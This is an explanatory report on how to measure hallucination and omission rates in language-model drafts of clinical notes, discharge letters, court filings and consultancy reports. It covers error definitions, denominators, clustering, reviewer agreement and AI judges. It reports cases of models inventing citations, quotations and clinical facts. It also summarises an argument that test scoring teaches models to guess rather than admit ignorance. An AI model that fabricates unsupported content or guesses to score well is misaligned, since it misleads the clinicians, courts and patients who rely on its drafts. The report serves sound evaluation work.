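# Hallucination rates in professional documents drafted by language models: how to measure them, and what small samples cannot rule out

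## What a hallucination rate is meant to tell a buyer

A hallucination rate is the share of a language model's output that contains invented or unsupported content. Hospitals, law firms and consultancies now use language models to write first drafts of documents that other people act on. Whether a vendor quotes the rate or the buyer measures it, its purpose is to predict how many faulty documents the model will produce in daily use. The rate comes from a limited number of checked documents, and the buyer wants to apply it to a much larger number of future ones.

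### The documents, and who signs them

In English hospitals, "ambient voice" tools record the conversation between clinician and patient, transcribe it and draft a clinical note. The NHS has announced a registry of 19 suppliers of these tools (NHS England, *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care*, 2026). It is also giving 505,000 staff access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, and expects them to use it for tasks such as drafting patient letters and helping with discharge (NHS England, *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools*). Other software drafts discharge summaries from the electronic health record instead of a recording, and a clinician signs them off (Yesil, *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, 2026).

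Most legal professionals use general-purpose AI at work, according to a survey cited in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), and so do many people who represent themselves in court. A trade association for British consultancies surveyed its members and found that around two thirds used AI to generate written content, Raconteur reported in May 2026.

Each kind of draft has a person who is responsible for it and a source record, which is the material a reader can check it against.

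| Document | Source record | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical note | Transcript of the consultation | The treating clinician |
| Discharge letter | The patient's file | A hospital clinician |
| Court filing | Case law, statutes, evidence | A lawyer, or the litigant in person |
| Consultancy report | The client's data, published literature | The firm, usually through a partner |

The person who signs a document is responsible for what it says. In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer US$1,000 over a brief written with the chatbot Claude, in which seven quotations attributed to earlier rulings were absent from those rulings or misrepresented. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk had caught other false quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without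 reading it.

### Hallucination, omission and major error

The word "hallucination" covers two faults. In the first, the draft contains something that its source record does not support. For *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), physicians annotated model responses to published case records, and one response wrongly included an "irregular pulse" among a patient's emergency department findings. In the second, the draft contains something untrue in the world. The standard legal example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit in New York in which two lawyers relied on at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, included quotations and internal citations. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* recounts that when the court asked for copies of the decisions,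 the lawyers supplied copies that also came from ChatGPT.

The two faults often occur together, but either can occur alone. Suppose a discharge letter says that a patient is allergic to penicillin, the file does not mention allergies, and the patient happens to be allergic. The statement is true but unsupported, and the next unsupported statement may be false. Now suppose the file gives the wrong dose of a drug and the letter copies it. The letter is wrong even though the model added nothing, and a reviewer who has only the file will not catch the error.

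An omission is relevant content in the source record that is missing from the draft. A hallucination rate alone does not measure omissions. For example, a letter that leaves out the decision to stop a blood thinner may contain no false sentences.

Most errors of either kind do little harm. Buyers fear major errors, which could change a consequential decision, such as a diagnosis, a treatment or a legal outcome, if nobody corrected them. How embarrassing an error is does not reliably show whether it is major. The Louisiana judge granted part of the lawyer's motion despite the seven quotations. But in a Mississippi case, the court issued a temporary restraining order that a law clerk had drafted with AI. The order contained a nonexistent precedent, fabricated excerpts of legislation and declarations from fictitious people. The district court called the errors clerical. An appeals court disagreed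 in October 2026, vacated the preliminary injunction and sent the case to another judge, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

### Why fluent models invent content

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-part explanation. A model first learns to imitate a large body of text, and some facts in that text, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern the model could use to work them out. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once in the training text, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training ought to teach it to admit ignorance, but most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model tuned to do well on them learns to guess. On this account, a model can still avoid inventing facts by declining to answer. The birthday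 argument fits a made-up legal precedent better than a made-up pulse in a clinical letter, because the model drafting the letter is given the patient's record. Even so, an empty heading in the letter template presents a similar choice between leaving it blank and filling it with something plausible.

### What the known cases show

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a 237-page review of the computer system behind its automated welfare penalties. It had paid the consultancy Deloitte A$440,000 for the review. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors in the report, including references to academic papers that did not exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. He spotted the first error because the report credited a colleague with a book Rudge had never heard of, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to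 partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*.

Deloitte's own account is more useful to a buyer than the scandal. In a letter later released by the Australian Department of Finance (2025), the firm said its team had used generative AI at the end of the project for two small publishing tasks: completing and formatting citations, and shortening an existing summary of a court case. Staff trained to check such output against sources reviewed it and corrected some errors, but "not all were identified". Deloitte repaid A$97,587, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), which drew on the Finance Department's evidence to the Senate. The report's recommendations did not change, so most of the errors were probably not major by the definition above, though Rudge thought the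 false quotation was serious in what was in effect an audit of legal compliance. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a year later the state of Western Australia was seeking a refund for another Deloitte report, which had fake references and wrong sums.

The EY Canada case shows that the hallucination rate depends on the rule for counting, even in a single document whose sources can all be checked. In late 2025, the firm published a 44-page report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes under the names of two partners and a senior manager. GPTZero, a company that sells a citation checker, examined the report's sources and published the results in *Chasing the Hallucinations*. EY took the report down and said that it had no connection with client work. GPTZero's check was reported to have found 16 bad sources out of 27, but accounts differ on what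 was wrong with them. Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'* describes the 16 as fabricated, misattributed or linked to broken pages, whereas Raconteur calls all 16 nonexistent and adds four more that "may not exist online". The share is 59% without those four and 74% with them. GPTZero also labelled some sources as hallucinated because their links did not work, though it conceded in one such entry that the article might have been removed.

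Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and he does not think the total is large, all things considered.

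The number of known cases is certainly lower than the number of affected filings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons: many hallucinations escape notice, judges do not write about all those they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely reach the databases researchers search. As Hicks points out, most of the known cases also involve people representing themselves, so they are weak evidence about a law firm with a research department.

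All these errors came to light because an outsider could look up a citation. Nobody outside the hospital can check a discharge letter that way, and the patient's own doctor, who receives the letter, may have no reason to doubt a wrong dose in it. The public cases therefore show that invented content gets past professional reviewers, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens, especially with clinical errors.

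### From cases to a rate

Measuring how often models hallucinate requires a denominator. For legal citations, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) provided one in *Who Checks the Citations?*. They gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models and looked up every case the models cited, more than 8,000 citations in total. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The lowest rate was 1.23% of citations, from versions of GPT-4o released in mid-2024. The rate for GPT-5.1, from late 2025, was 6.57%. A buyer can use that rate to estimate that a GPT-5.1 brief with 30 citations would contain about two hallucinated ones on average. The estimate holds only for similar work, and Liu and colleagues modelled their prompts on filings that had already got people into trouble.

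Clinical buyers have less evidence to rely on. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, discusses a review of 30 medical summarisation studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. The checklist also gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for reported hallucination rates. That range is too wide for a hospital to plan with, so a careful hospital will check some of its own letters.

The checked letters are a sample that stands in for all the letters the model will write. If reviewers find a minor error in 12 letters out of 300, the observed rate is 4%. The true rate, which applies to next year's letters too, is probably close to 4% but may differ, since another 300 letters might have included 9 with errors, or 15. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. For 12 in 300, the 95% interval is roughly 2% to 7%. The "95%" means that, over many samples, the method produces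 ranges that include the true rate about 95% of the time. All of this assumes that the sample resembles the letters to come and that the reviewers caught the errors in it.

### Three hundred letters

Suppose a hospital group wants a language model to draft its discharge letters, about 50,000 a year. The model would read the patient's file and write the letter, and a clinician would sign it. Before deciding, the group has clinicians check 300 drafts against the files. They find some clumsy phrasing and a few small slips, but no major errors.

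The observed rate of major errors is 0%, but using that figure in the business case could understate the true rate. If the true rate were one letter in 1,000, about three in four samples of 300 would still contain no major errors, so a clean sample would not reliably distinguish that model from a flawless one. At that rate, the group would produce some 50 letters a year that could change a patient's treatment for the worse. Zero errors in 300 letters is also compatible with a true rate near one in 100, which would mean about 500 such letters a year.

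The hallucination rate in drafts also differs from the rate in the letters a hospital sends. The signing clinician will catch some errors, and a hospital may reasonably count on that, but the 300 checks did not measure how many errors signing clinicians catch. Reviewers can miss errors, as Deloitte's did when they read the output before it went out. If the clinicians who did the 300 checks also missed a major error, the results would count that letter as sound.

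If the model made major errors in one letter in ten, the group would almost certainly have found some in its 300 letters. The group still needs to know the highest rate of major errors that this sample can't rule out, and whether that rate would be acceptable for 50,000 patients.

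## Deciding what counts as an error, and out of what total

The hospital group's clinicians found no major errors in 300 discharge letters. Other clinicians could have agreed with them about every fact in the files and still reported a dozen errors in the same letters, because they defined an error differently. Whoever runs such a check has to decide, before the review starts, what the reviewers should count and what total to divide the count by. Published studies make these choices differently, which is one reason their rates are so far apart.

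### A definition for clinical notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had doctors check 450 clinical notes sentence by sentence. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which has its own note-drafting product. They ran 18 experiments, each on 25 consultation transcripts, and changed the prompt or the workflow between experiments. Most of the notes came from GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model.

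Two doctors, from a pool of 50, reviewed each note. They searched the transcript for evidence of every sentence in the note and labelled the sentence a hallucination if they found none. They also went through the transcript sentence by sentence and recorded an omission wherever something clinically relevant was missing from the note. A senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled disagreements. The reviewers found 191 hallucinated sentences, of four types:

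| Type | What went wrong | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The transcript has no evidence for the statement | An urgent referral to the emergency department that nobody had mentioned | 82 |
| Negation | The note denies a relevant fact | "No other significant symptoms", for a patient who felt tired and hot | 56 |
| Contextual | The note mixes up separate topics | Mould and dust at home become a hazard at work | 33 |
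| Causality | The note supplies a cause that the doctor did not give | Chest pain that is "possibly stress related" | 20 |

An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. All other errors counted as minor. Of the 191 hallucinations, 84 were major. Errors of the same type can differ in severity. Among the fabrications, the invented emergency referral was major, but invented advice to rest and carry on with a painkiller was minor. If a vendor reports errors only by type, the buyer can't tell how many are major.

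Asgari and colleagues then graded the major errors by the harm they might do, using a scheme adapted from medical device safety. The grade depends on how badly an error could injure patients and how many it could affect. The grades are "catastrophic" (several deaths), "major" (one death), "considerable", "significant" and "minor". "Major" therefore has two meanings in the study, and a major error could in principle carry only minor harm. To estimate risk, they combined the grade with a likelihood, from "very low" (under 1%) to "very high" (over 90%). In a single experiment, an error could fall in the lowest band only if it was not found at all, because one affected note in 25 is already 4%.

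### Legal errors beyond the invented case

For legal drafts, Liu and colleagues list five kinds of citation error, all of which they found in real court filings:

- The cited case does not exist.
- The name belongs to one case and the reference to another.
- The case is right but the page number is wrong.
- The words in quotation marks do not appear in the case.
- The case exists but does not support the point.

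As an example of the last kind, a lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for what a plaintiff must prove about the exact words of a defamatory statement, but the decision does not discuss that requirement.

The 6.57% rate for GPT-5.1 covers only nonexistent cases and mismatched names, so Liu and colleagues call their measure a lower bound. A rate measured this way would not include false quotations from real rulings, such as the seven in the Louisiana brief.

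Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that an invented case is the simplest failure and that evaluators should ask whether the cited authority supports the claim. Suppose someone has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks a chatbot whether they have 30 days to appeal. The chatbot says yes and cites a real rule on appeal deadlines that does set a 30-day limit. The answer is wrong because the next paragraph of the same rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. It would still pass a check for nonexistent citations and a check that the rule contains the words "30 days".

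The proposal is to count errors per "consequential legal claim", meaning a statement that, if false, could change what the user does. A reviewer records whether the source supports each claim directly, by inference or only in part. If the source does not support the claim, the reviewer records whether it contradicts the claim, does not address it, does not apply to the situation, or leaves the question unsettled. The proposal also covers law that is out of date or from the wrong jurisdiction, and opinions that do not bind the court.

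There is a strong case for counting unsupported citations, because they can mislead a court as badly as fake ones. The evidence on how common they are is weaker. Taranukhin and Shwartz tested their labels on 18 short answers that they had written themselves, including some designed to cite a real source and still be wrong. The test shows that reviewers can judge whether a source exists separately from whether it supports the claim, but it doesn't measure how often a model cites real sources that don't support its claims. Support is also harder to judge. They expect reviewers to agree less about inferences than about whether a case exists, and they estimate that a difficult question would take 30 to 60 minutes of annotation and legal review. A law firm should probably count both kinds of error but report them separately, so that disputes about support don't affect the count of invented cases.

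Legal studies also define "major" differently. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from late 2024 on 100 everyday legal problems, each set once in Los Angeles, once in London and once in Sydney. Each model had to answer the question, cite a law and summarise it. Two lawyers compared the summaries with the laws. They labelled a summary a minor hallucination if it was accurate in most but not all essential respects, and a major one if it was worse than that. They found a hallucination in 54% of the 900 replies and a major one in 36%.

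This scale measures accuracy, whereas Asgari and colleagues' test measures consequences. One model wrote that a Sydney court could issue an arrest warrant for a defendant who absconds, but cited a provision about prisoners whose parole has been revoked. The lawyers called this a major hallucination because the summary had nothing to do with the cited law, even though the advice may well have been sound. Conversely, a summary that is wrong only about a filing deadline could count as a minor hallucination, although missing the deadline might lose the case. A buyer therefore can't use the 36% to estimate how often a draft would do damage.

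The same study shows how much the choice of total can matter. Curran and colleagues included in their total of 900 replies 86 in which the model said that no written law applied. Google's Gemini gave 75 of those 86.

| Model | Hallucinations as a share of all replies | As a share of replies that cited a law |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 56% |

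The three models perform about equally across all replies, but Gemini is clearly the worst among replies that cited a law. Gemini's replies that cited no law should count as correct on that point if no written law applied, but if Gemini was avoiding hard questions, the 53% makes its performance look better than it was.

### When the draft draws a conclusion

A consultation transcript rarely contains everything that a good note should. A doctor may hear about burning pain after meals and order a test for a stomach infection without ever saying "peptic ulcer", yet expect the note to include that diagnosis. The model has to infer the diagnosis, which is a hallucination under a literal reading of the definition because nobody said it.

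In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) measured how much the definition of an error affects the hallucination rate. They work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software. They had an AI judge check notes that a language model had written from 100 transcripts, using two sets of instructions. The judge flagged 35.2% of claims on average when told to flag every claim that the conversation did not state directly. The rate on the same notes fell to 9.1% when it was told to accept any conclusion that a trained clinician would reasonably draw from the symptoms. Human annotators arrived at 10.4%.

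Inference does not explain the whole drop, because the two set-ups differed in other ways. Under the strict instructions, the judge flagged "emesis" when the patient had said "vomiting", and "lisinopril" when the patient had used the brand name Zestril. No clinician would call these hallucinations. The revised judge had a rule that brand and generic names are equivalent, looked up terms in medical reference databases, and compared each claim with facts from the whole consultation instead of one section. Vachhani and colleagues did not measure these changes separately, so how many of the 26 points come from inference alone is unknown. The agreement with human annotators is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two reviewers can each flag about a tenth of the claims but choose different ones.

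Some of the conclusions the revised judge accepted are open to dispute. One note included advice to consider a specialist referral if symptoms persisted. The doctor had not said this, but the judge accepted it because such a referral is standard care. A colleague who later reads the note will believe the doctor planned the referral. In the same consultation, the patient said he had smoked for about fifteen years. The note recorded a "15 pack-year history", which means a pack a day for fifteen years, but he had not said how much he smoked.

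Asgari and colleagues' reviewers were stricter. They counted a sentence linking a patient's cough to smoking as a minor hallucination, even though a reviewer described the assessment as accurate. Another draft note suggested an upper respiratory tract infection or a flare-up of chronic lung disease, in view of the patient's smoking and surroundings. The reviewers marked this as a major hallucination because the doctor had not made the connection. An AI judge with Vachhani and colleagues' more permissive instructions might have accepted both sentences.

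The written definition explains only part of the gap between studies. Asgari and colleagues had a strict rule and found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, while the human annotators in the Augnito study flagged 10.4% of claims. The models, notes and units all differed. The reviewers may also have differed in how strictly they applied their rules, which can change a count even when the definition stays the same.

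A discharge letter raises the same problem. Suppose the file shows that a patient had a high potassium result on Tuesday and stopped taking ramipril, a blood pressure drug, on Wednesday. The draft says that the hospital stopped ramipril because of the potassium. This is plausible, since ramipril can raise potassium, but if the real reason was a cough, the patient's own doctor now has a wrong reason for avoiding the drug. The hospital could have its reviewers sort statements into those the file states, those a clinician could reasonably infer from it, and those with neither kind of support. It can then publish the error rate with and without the inferences counted as errors, so readers can see how much they affect it. It would be sensible to accept causes, diagnoses and plans only if the file states them, because wrong guesses about these do the most damage.

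### From sentences to whole documents

The best-known figure from Asgari and colleagues is 1.47%, which is 191 hallucinated sentences out of 12,999. It sounds low because it is a rate per sentence, and a patient's note contains many sentences. The 450 notes averaged about 29 sentences each, so there were 0.42 hallucinated sentences per note, including 0.19 with a major hallucination.

Those are averages, and some notes will have had several errors. To estimate the document-level rate, suppose that every sentence has the same probability p of containing a hallucination, whatever the other sentences contain. A single sentence is then sound with probability 1 − p, and a note of m sentences is sound throughout with probability (1 − p)^m. The share of notes with at least one hallucination is therefore

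1 − (1 − p)^m

With p = 0.0147 and m = 29, this comes to about 35%. Major hallucinations occurred in 84 of the 12,999 sentences, which gives p = 0.0065 and a result of about 17%. The same data therefore give a hallucination rate of about one in 70 when counted by sentence and roughly one in three when counted by note. If the notes were twice as long and the rate per sentence stayed the same, 57% of them would contain a hallucination and 31% a major one.

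In practice errors tend to cluster. A model that gets a drug's name wrong may repeat the mistake in the history, the medication list and the plan, which puts three bad sentences in one note. The more bad sentences share a note, the fewer notes a given number of them affects. Based on the sentence rate alone, the 191 bad sentences could have affected anywhere from about seven notes (under 2%), if they filled whole notes, to 191 notes (42%), if each was in a different note.

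The 1.47% reported by Asgari and colleagues is an average over all 18 experiments, including prompts they tried and rejected, and this pooling is one source of clustering. In experiment 15, they gave the model a deliberately poor note and asked it to repair it. In experiment 17, clinicians wrote the notes themselves, and experiment 18 used transcripts from another dataset. Experiment 5 contributed the most hallucinations. The model first listed the facts in the transcript and then wrote the note from the list, and the 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, 25 of them major. An earlier prompt had produced nine, four of them major. Experiment 5 therefore accounted for 6% of the notes but 28% of all the hallucinations and 30% of the major ones.

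Without experiment 5, the average falls to 0.32 hallucinations per note, and 0.14 major ones. Applying the formula separately to experiment 5 and to the rest, assuming notes of equal length, gives 89% and 28% of notes, or 31% overall. Accounting for the mix of good and bad prompts therefore lowers the estimate from 35% to 31%, before allowing for any clustering within an experiment. Because the 1.47% figure also combines these prompts, it is not the error rate of any product. The company's two best prompts produced one and two major hallucinations in 25 notes each, far too few notes to establish a rate.

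*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports both the number of errors and the number of affected notes, which together show that errors clustered in the commercial products tested. The researchers used AI models to search 565 notes from three AI note-takers for errors and to verify what the search found. They counted 618 errors, or 1.09 per note. If these had fallen on the notes at random, about two thirds of the notes would have had at least one, but only 31.3% did, and one note had 18.

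Part of that difference comes from double counting. Fox and colleagues searched each note twelve times for different kinds of fault, and if two searches found the same error, they counted it twice. By one method of merging duplicates, the 618 findings are about 265 distinct errors. Scattered at random, 265 errors would affect 37% of the notes, which is not far above 31.3%. Another method leaves between 352 and 529 distinct errors, which would affect 46% to 61% of the notes. The errors do cluster, but how strongly depends on what counts as one error. A reviewer's instructions have to define this too, for example by saying whether a wrong dose that appears in three places is one error or three.

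*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) shows a similar pattern in a smaller sample. Three AI tools answered questions about a set of documents, and 12 of the 40 answers contained hallucinations. The faulty answers averaged 4 hallucinations each for Gemini, 3 for Google's NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT, or about 31 in all. If those 31 had been spread at random across the 40 answers, about 54% of the answers would have contained at least one, instead of 30%.

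Calculating the document-level rate from a sentence rate requires knowing how the errors cluster. A team already reading whole letters can avoid this problem by recording whether each one contains a major error. This takes almost no extra time and gives the hospital the figure it needs, since one major error is enough to harm a patient.

Rounding can also hide a serious document-level rate. Suppose each letter has 29 sentences, and one letter in 1,000 contains a major error in a single sentence. The rate per sentence is then about 0.003%. A vendor that rounds to two decimal places would report 0.00%, even though the hospital group would produce about 50 such letters a year.

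### Splitting sentences into claims

Sentences also vary in how many claims they contain. A discharge letter might include the sentence "Started apixaban 5 mg twice daily for atrial fibrillation, diagnosed in March", which gives a drug, a dose, a frequency, a reason and a date. If only the date is wrong, a reviewer counting sentences records one error in one sentence, while one counting claims records one error in five claims. A model could lower its sentence-level rate by putting its errors into fewer, longer sentences.

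*FActScore* (2023) made it common to count single claims, which the paper calls atomic facts. A language model or a person splits a text into short statements that each contain one piece of information. Each statement is then checked against a chosen source, and the score is the share of statements the source supports. A text with 40 statements, 38 of them supported, scores 95%, which corresponds to a hallucination rate of 5%.

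According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, the score rests on three assumptions: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a statement, that all statements are equally important, and that the source does not contradict or repeat itself. A patient's file can violate all three. Reasonable clinicians disagree about whether a file supports an inference, a wrong dose of a blood thinner matters more than a wrong ward name, and a long file may list two doses of the same drug, one of them out of date.

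The number of claims in a text depends partly on which model splits it. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *FACTEHR*, had four language models split 2,168 clinical notes from three American hospital systems into claims. On discharge summaries, OpenAI's o1-mini produced 1.55 claims per sentence, GPT-4o 1.30, Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.98 and the small open model Llama 3 8B 0.60. The models' counts differed more on discharge summaries than on any other type of note.

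At 1.55 claims per sentence, a 30-sentence letter with one invented claim has about 47 claims and a hallucination rate of 2.2%. At 0.60, it has 18 claims and a rate of 5.6%, even if reviewers agree completely about what is wrong with the letter. If the model that splits the text leaves out the invented claim, nobody will check it, and the letter will seem sound. Experts who examined 20 of the split notes found only one complete. These were models from 2024, and newer ones probably split text better, but buyers should still compare claim-level rates only when the same method produced the claims.

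Counting errors by claim is useful for comparing two versions of a product, because it captures more about each letter than a single yes or no. It is less useful for judging safety if all claims are weighted equally. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of models that read Indian outpatient prescriptions, addresses this by reporting counts separately by severity, with an invented laboratory result in a more serious tier than an invented administrative detail. It also uses counts because a percentage alone does not show whether it is based on a handful of events or hundreds.

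*RxScribe Bench* also reports an older overall rate, which can't be converted to or from the severity counts. The severity counts include each invented entry once. The overall rate counts every wrong field and every wrong column in the medicine table, so one invented medicine can add several errors. Dividing the number of invented entries by the number of fields would give a plausible but meaningless percentage, because the numerator and denominator would count different things.

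### Why omissions need their own total

An error rate calculated as a share of the sentences or claims in a draft cannot include missing facts, because they are not in the draft. The *FActScore* paper states that its score ignores what a text leaves out, and that a model may score higher by writing fewer facts.

The total for omissions has to come from the source record. Asgari and colleagues used the sentences of the transcripts. Out of 49,590, the reviewers marked 1,712 as wrongly left out, which is 3.45%, and 286 of these omissions were major. Comparing the two percentages is misleading, because a transcript had about 110 sentences and a note only 29:

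| | Major hallucinations | Major omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 84 | 286 |
| Out of | 12,999 note sentences | 49,590 transcript sentences |
| Rate | 0.65% | 0.58% |
| Average per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Major omissions had a slightly lower rate than major hallucinations, but there were more than three times as many per note. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission was (44% against 16.7%), and conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is true of an individual error, but there were so many more omissions that a patient's note was more likely to lack something important than to contain a major hallucination, unless the major omissions were far more concentrated in a few notes.

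Hallucination and omission rates can also move in opposite directions. When Asgari and colleagues revised their prompt, omissions fell and hallucinations rose slightly. Clinicians' own notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions. A vendor that published only hallucination rates could claim that the model did better than the clinicians, and a sceptic could use the omissions to argue the opposite.

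The number of transcript sentences is also an imperfect total, because it includes greetings, repetition and small talk that a good note leaves out. These sentences enlarge the total and lower the omission rate, so the rate would look better for a chatty consultation than for a brisk one. A better total is the number of facts the document ought to contain, although someone then has to decide which facts those are.

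A list of required facts also makes checking easier, because it is hard to notice what is absent from a fluent letter. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to Fox and colleagues' audit, found that AI judges have this weakness too. Its remedy was for the evaluator to list the facts in the source and ask whether the note contains each one, instead of asking whether anything is missing. Most of the improvement came from requiring a separate verdict on every fact, rather than from the list alone.

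For discharge letters, the hospital group could draw up such a list before the review: the diagnosis, every change to the patient's medication, allergies, pending test results and follow-up appointments. A reviewer would mark which of these items are in the file and which are in the letter. If 300 files contained 2,400 required items and the letters lacked 48 of them, the omission rate would be 2% of required items. As with hallucinations, the reviewer would also record whether each letter had at least one major omission, because the 48 missing items might be spread over 48 letters or concentrated in ten.

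The group would still have to decide what to do about facts that are in the wrong place. Fox and colleagues examined 40 suspected omissions that their AI reviewers had rejected. The reviewers had rejected ten of them because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. That is reasonable if someone reads the whole note. But suppose the fourth paragraph of a letter mentions that the hospital stopped a blood thinner, while the medication list at the end still includes it. A family doctor who updates the prescription from the list will keep the patient on the drug.

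## Choosing who checks the drafts, and how strictly

Once the hospital group has defined an error, it can ask clinicians to check the letters, use an AI judge (a language model that checks drafts written by a language model), or compare statements in the letters with a reference database, as courts do when they look up citations. Every checker misses some errors and flags some correct content, so the measured error rate depends on the checker as well as the drafts.

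Evaluators have little standard practice to copy. *Validating Digital Scribes*, a review of research on AI note-taking tools, found that none of the studies used an established, published validation framework.

### How far experts agree

Most studies use expert review as the standard for judging everything else, but experts often disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (2026), 31 clinicians in Flanders judged a model's summaries of the same 30 discharge letters. They answered 61 questions about the layout of each summary and 33 about its content, such as whether the admission date was correct. Agreement between pairs of clinicians, measured by Cohen's kappa, had a median of 0.36 and ranged from 0.07 to 0.56. The clinicians agreed least about medication, the section with the most hallucinations.

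Kappa measures how far two reviewers agree beyond what chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means two checkers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Suppose two clinicians each flag 10% of the hospital group's 300 letters. If they flagged letters at random, they would still agree on 82% of the letters, because both would flag 1% and both would pass 81%. If they actually agree on 88%, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, which is close to the Flemish median.

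In that example, 12 letters get a flag from both clinicians, and another 36 get a flag from only one. If the group counts only the letters that both flagged, the error rate is 4%. If one flag is enough, it is 16%. If a third clinician settled the disputes, the rate would fall in between.

The Flemish study also reports a near-perfect intraclass correlation of 0.945, which overstates how much the clinicians agreed about content. This coefficient compares the variation between items with the variation between reviewers. Almost everyone answered yes to the layout questions, and the researchers explain that such lopsided answers can lower kappa and raise the intraclass correlation. The kappa therefore somewhat understates the clinicians' agreement. On a typical content question, about 84% of them gave the same answer.

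Agreement was also poor in a study by Bergman and colleagues (2026), which *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* summarises. Ten clinicians decided whether errors flagged by a vendor's AI judge were real, and their agreement was 0.24, measured by Gwet's AC1. Like kappa, AC1 corrects for chance agreement, but it is less distorted when most answers are the same. The two clinicians in the 300-letter example would score 0.85 on AC1, against 0.33 on kappa, so the Flemish 0.36 and Bergman and colleagues' 0.24 are not directly comparable. For yes-or-no verdicts, an AC1 of 0.24 means that two clinicians gave the same answer at most 62% of the time. Flagged statements are probably harder to judge than ordinary ones, but the error rate depends on those judgements.

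Low agreement between reviewers weakens other evidence too. *AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice* advises caution about its blinded external assessment of notes because the reviewers agreed so little.

Experts also miss errors. In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), also summarised in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted. In another vendor study, by Bergman and colleagues, clinicians flagged errors in 6.2% of AI-generated notes, while an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed errors, the software may have raised false alarms, or both.

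Written criteria probably help graders agree. When two AI models graded the importance of clinical details without a rubric, their kappa was 0.18. Two models that followed a written rubric reached 0.66, although the researchers had also changed the pair of models and the set of details.

### One set of notes, two instructions

Fox and colleagues measured how much the hallucination rate depends on the review standard, the instruction that tells a reviewer when to call something an error. They work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, so they have a commercial interest in showing that evaluation is difficult. They used none of Composo's products in the measurements, and they published their prompts and the verified findings.

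The audit of 565 notes mentioned earlier ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI note-takers. Of these, 57 were recorded British consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated American encounters, and 40 were scenarios the researchers had written. One product wrote two versions of each note.

Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, ran the twelve searches of each note and flagged 13,678 possible errors. It rated 7,780 of them unimportant, and the researchers dropped those. The other 5,898 went to a panel of two models, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both read the full transcript and note and tried to refute each suspected error. If they disagreed, a third model decided. The panel upheld 618 errors, in 177 of the notes (31.3%).

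The 95% interval for that share, 27.0% to 35.6%, accounts for which consultations were sampled but not for who reviewed the notes. The largest group of errors involved allergies and medication. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. The note-takers had no access to patient records, so some of the errors were invented names, sexes and dates that a product connected to those records might have looked up. Excluding these errors lowers the share of affected notes to 24.8%.

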